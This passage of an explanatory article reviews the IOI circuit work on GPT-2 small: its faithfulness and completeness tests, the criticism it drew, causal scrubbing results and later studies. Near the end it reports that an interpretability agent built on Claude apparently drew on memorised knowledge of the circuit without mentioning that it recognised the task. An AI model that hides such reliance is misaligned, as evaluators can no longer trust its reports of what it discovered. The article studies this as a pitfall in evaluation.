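With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for subsets with large gaps by adding one head at a time, each time choosing from a random sample the head that widened the gap most. The worst subset they found gave a gap of 3.09, nearly the size of the model's whole score. The circuit is clearly incomplete, but it is hard to say what is missing because the worst subsets mixed heads from several classes. One contained two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head.

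Minimality requires every head $v$ to be necessary. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, but the threshold was low. The effects ranged from about 37% of the model's score for Duplicate Token Head 0.1 to about 1% for two of the backup heads. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a head also passes if removing it raises the score. Name Mover 9.6 passed this way, since removing it after the other two Name Movers raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

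A simpler baseline circuit had 13 heads: the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition Heads, the Previous Token Heads, two Duplicate Token Heads, and two Induction Heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But tests on random subsets of heads and on whole classes quickly showed that it was incomplete, so the full circuit's 13 extra heads do capture something real. Both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search for bad cases.

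### Sentences that mislead the model

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the text. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. As a control, they made the extra sentences about John instead. The error rate was then 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

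The correct prediction is modest evidence for the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit. The model also still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in about three-quarters of them. The three-step procedure can't explain that, because it would have no name left to output when both are repeated. The S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model favored one name over the other.

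### What the paper left unexplained

The circuit's heads work alongside feed-forward layers that Wang and colleagues left switched on and mostly did not study. Knocking out the first of these layers made the model prefer the wrong name. A possible reason, given in TransformerLens, is that in GPT-2 small this layer acts as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so almost everything later depends on it. Knocking out any one of the other 11 layers did little harm, but knocking out all 11 took the logit difference to −1.1. Together they evidently contribute something, but the paper doesn't identify what. It also leaves open the role of layer norm, the model's rescaling step.

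The other gap is why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". Path patching into their keys identified the three fuzzy heads, while no head had a significant effect through their queries. Cao and colleagues have a possible answer for head 8.6. One of its query components responds to prepositions such as "to" and matches a key component that responds to names and pronouns, more strongly on second mentions. Deleting this pair from the weights largely suppressed the head's attention to the second "John". This would also explain why no earlier head mattered for the queries, since the word "to" is already at the position the head attends from. So far, Cao and colleagues have shown this for one of the four heads and one sentence, and they measured the change in attention, not in the model's answer.

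## What did Wang and the co-authors conclude, and how has it held up?

Wang and the co-authors drew two broad conclusions from the IOI work. The first was that causal interventions, which change something inside a model and measure the effect on its output, are a very powerful way to find out how the model works if the researcher picks the right comparison. The second was that people could come to understand large models this way. Later research supports the first conclusion fairly well, but the second remains unproven.

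### Which views are Wang's own?

In November 2022 Wang posted a Twitter thread summarizing the paper, the only known account of the work under Wang's name alone. The team also published a companion post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, about how they chose the task and what they learned from it. They wrote it as "we", so readers can't tell which opinions were Wang's.

Wang, Conmy and Variengien discuss the paper themselves in the recorded walkthrough, which has an overview of about an hour followed by a technical reading. Nanda's notes to the recording list ideas for further research, some credited to Variengien and some to Conmy, but none to Wang. The team's opinions about interpretability in general come mostly from the companion post, so they are joint opinions.

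### Causal interventions and their pitfalls

The team thought the easiest way to understand a model's internal activity was to connect it to facts about the input. Patching activations from one input into another does this if the inputs differ in only one respect, such as the order of the names. They also liked that they could compare the results of all such experiments using the same unit, the logit difference.

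Choosing the other input is difficult. In their early knockouts, Wang and the co-authors used averages over sentences that all repeated a name, which made the heads that detect repetition look unimportant. They concluded that researchers should ask what information the replacement still contains and what the rest of the model will do with it. This experience also helped inspire causal scrubbing, which by the time of the companion post they considered a more robust check than the three criteria in their paper.

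Simple knockouts can mislead even with good comparison sentences, because other heads may compensate. The team found redundancy in every main class, each of which contained several heads. They had more trouble when many components each contributed a little, as when they tried to find out why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. They suspected that most language model behaviour is like this, with huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb spread across the network. If so, most behaviours would be harder to explain than IOI.

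In a later review on the forum, Nanda ranked the paper among the best interpretability work of 2022, largely because of its methods. Patching already existed, but this was the first time Nanda had seen anyone use it to uncover a circuit. Nanda added that such interventions also worked on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. But findings from such interventions hold only for the kind of sentence the researcher tested, whereas an explanation based on the model's weights could in principle apply to any text.

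### Looking under the streetlight

The team called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. A task with clear steps seemed more likely to depend on a single circuit with clear parts. They warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. But they wanted to study the task in a real language model, partly to look for evidence that interpreting large ones "wasn't doomed".

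Even IOI may not have a single circuit. The logit difference varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of around 40% of the mean, and Wang and the co-authors had no good explanation for this. They suspected that the model used slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one that was most active overall. In reply to a question, a member of the team suggested that other components might also adjust the prediction according to the meaning of the object, since a bone might be given to a dog, while a kiss is more likely to be given to a person.

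Another forum reviewer, who had helped the team respond to its ICLR referees, thought the easy task was a weakness, though an understandable one in such an early paper. The reviewer worried that influential papers on tasks with clear steps had drawn attention away from memorisation, word statistics and rules of thumb. Nanda was more positive about narrow tasks, because a component often does different jobs in different contexts and a narrow task lets researchers ignore most of them. Nanda thought studying a narrow task might be enough to debug a particular failure, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users.

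That defence is reasonable, but it holds only if someone can write a set of sentences that captures the failure as neatly as the IOI templates capture IOI. For a chatbot that misbehaves in long and varied conversations, writing such a set may take most of the effort.

### What the referees objected to

Nanda called the ICLR paper the joint first on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference. In the abstracts for ICLR and the earlier NeurIPS workshop, Wang and colleagues said the task "requires logical reasoning". They counted 28 heads in those abstracts but 26 in the November 2022 paper, and there is no known public explanation for the difference. The conference pages may have kept the abstract of an earlier draft. The team revised its knockout method during the project, which could have changed which heads qualified.

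According to the forum reviewer who helped with the responses, one ICLR referee noticed that the paper defined the task incorrectly. It described IOI as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether "Mary" got a higher logit than "John". A model could pass that test while giving most of its probability to "the". GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so the difference matters in practice. The team clarified the definition late in the process.

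The same reviewer objected to comparing the circuit with the full model by their average logit differences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has a logit difference of 5 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit has 1 on the first and 5 on the second. Both average 3, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful, even though it is wrong by 4 on each sentence. According to the reviewer, the IOI circuit does much worse if one averages the size of the gap on each sentence instead. The reviewer still thought the original measure was right for this paper, because some of the variation between sentences may be noise that no explanation needs to cover. That defence is fair if the goal is to explain why the model usually succeeds, but much weaker if the goal is to explain why it sometimes fails.

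ICLR's program chairs accepted the paper but asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and for changes to claims that the evidence did not support. The forum reviewer said several strong claims had been toned down during the process, and thought better of academic peer review as a result.

A reader of the companion post also questioned whether the model's method counts as reasoning. A person might work out that John is probably giving the drink to someone already mentioned, and that if the recipient were John the sentence would say "himself", which leaves Mary. GPT-2 small instead seems to avoid a name because it appeared twice. The two methods give the same answer on the templates but can give different answers on other sentences.

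### The causal scrubbing test

Variengien, a member of the team, ran the strictest early test of the circuit, using causal scrubbing, and posted the results in a comment on the companion post. The routes in the circuit received the original sentence, while the rest of the model received a sentence from the same template with different, randomly chosen names. If the explanation were complete, the model would have performed about as well as before.

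In the first version, Variengien let the signal pass freely through feed-forward layers along the circuit's routes, since the paper had not tried to explain those layers. The logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. The second version allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, along with some feed-forward processing on the way in. The logit difference was then 0.83, or 22% of the original.

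Both figures are far below the 87% in the paper's faithfulness test, and Variengien gave two reasons. The first is that the tests replace activations with different things. The faithfulness test uses an average over many sentences, which mostly removes information. Causal scrubbing uses activations from one other sentence, which carry that sentence's names and can push the model towards a wrong answer.

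The other reason is that causal scrubbing tests routes as well as heads. In the faithfulness test, any later head can use the output of a head in the circuit, even through a route the team never described. For example, the Name Movers can use the Induction Heads' output at the second "John". In causal scrubbing they can't, because the proposed explanation has no direct route between them. A circuit can therefore have the right heads and score well on faithfulness even if the explanation omits much of how information moves between them.

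The results also varied greatly between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13, larger than either mean. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name in about a fifth of sentences in the first version and about a third in the second. With 100 sentences, though, the means are fairly reliable. Variengien did not know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names triggered different structures in the model.

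Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit was probably one of the best small sets of routes for explaining the behaviour, but many other routes also mattered, and nobody had a short description of them. This seems right. Showing that a small part of the model accounts for half the effect is a real finding, but it falls well short of the "end-to-end" explanation the paper set out to give.

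### Later tests on other sentences

Later evidence partly supported the suspicion about names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), a forum post, tested GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that fit the original templates in which the repeated name comes first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, or roughly 120,000 sentences, compared with 0.7% in the paper's random sample from all its templates. The failures were not spread evenly over the names, which the post summarized as "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI." The model is still right nearly all the time, but its average accuracy over many names doesn't show how badly it does on some of them.

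Nainani and colleagues (2024) returned to sentences in which both names repeat. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they pointed out that adding "Mary was happy" after the first clause leaves the three-step procedure with no name to output. GPT-2 small still gave the right answer with about 89% confidence. In tests with one and two extra mentions of the indirect object, they found that the model reused all the heads in the original circuit. They called the mechanism that lets the circuit succeed "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

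The circuit's definition may help it here. It includes the repetition-detecting heads only at the second "John", so testing it by averaging out the rest of the model also removes much of the signal that "Mary" appeared twice. The full model does receive that signal, which means the circuit could do well for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model. Nainani and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the heads are useful beyond the original templates, but their work also suggests that the three-step procedure oversimplifies what the heads do.

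In another forum analysis, the writer tested a subtler change by comparing 128 matched pairs of sentences, such as "John and Mary went to Mary Park" and the same sentence with "Cedar Park". Repeating "Mary" lowered the average logit difference by only 0.23, and the share of correct answers fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, or about one pair. In the paper's own misleading sentences, where Mary "had a good day", the logit difference had fallen by more than 2.

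The Duplicate Token Heads did detect the extra "Mary". From that position, they gave more than half of their attention to the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none from "Cedar". But the S-Inhibition Heads still attended mostly to the second "John". In the paper's misleading sentences they had also attended to the second "Mary", which fits the larger drop there. Apparently, repeating a name isn't enough to make the model avoid it. The name's role in the sentence is an obvious candidate for what else matters, since "Mary" in "Mary Park" is not a person doing anything. The author looked only at attention and answers, without patching any heads, so the cause remains unknown.

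It is also unclear how far the circuit extends to other models. In Nanda's notes, Conmy suggests that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, solves IOI through combinations of feed-forward layers. A set of models trained at Stanford all seemed to do the task the same way as each other. These were early observations meant as starting points for research, but the GPT-Neo case suggests that two models can do the same task in quite different ways.

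### IOI as a test for new methods

The circuit became a common reference point for people who develop interpretability methods. In 2025 a team included IOI as one of four tasks in a public benchmark because researchers had already studied it so much. They chose two of the other tasks because nobody had studied them in this way. They also kept one set of test sentences private, so entrants had to submit their circuits for scoring and could not tune them to those sentences.

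The circuit's fame has since become a problem for this kind of testing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that takes the components of a known circuit and tries to work out what each one does. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and could design its own sentences, patch components and inspect attention. GPT-5 then judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well across six circuits, two of them for IOI, but a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer straight away did about as well.

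Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run experiments. Claude listed the heads by number and explained their roles. It got the Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads exactly right, but added two heads to the Duplicate Token class that the paper does not include. Claude had never mentioned recognising the task during the earlier analysis.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Below 70%, accuracy hardly fell, which could mean either that Claude had memorized the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. In any case, reproducing the IOI circuit is no longer good evidence that an AI system can discover a circuit by itself.

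Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't depend on anyone's description, and it gives some support to the classes in the 2022 paper. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads on 40 sentences per task and checked whether heads in the same class were more interchangeable than heads in different classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI classes scored 0.21, while random groups scored −0.28. The published classes for the other four circuits they tested all scored lower than IOI's, but 0.21 is modest and implies that the boundaries between classes are blurry.

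Other researchers had described one head in the IOI circuit of a different model, Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues had reduced the risk of mislabeling heads by testing some of their labels on random tokens, but they did not test every class this way.

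### The hope of understanding larger models

Wang and colleagues wrote at the end of their abstract that the work "provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". One success on a task chosen for being easy is only weak evidence for this. The forum reviewer who criticised the choice of task also noted that an explanation can recover most of a model's performance and still miss what makes the model good. This problem applies to most work on circuits.

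In the reviewer's example, random guessing has a prediction loss of 10 (lower is better), the full model has 2.1, and the part of the model that researchers can explain has 2.6. The explanation therefore recovers 93.7% of the model's improvement over guessing. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6. The missing 6.3% would then contain everything the larger model had gained from its size, possibly including the abilities that worry safety researchers most. By this standard, even an 87% score on IOI is little evidence that the method could explain the newest abilities of a much more capable model.
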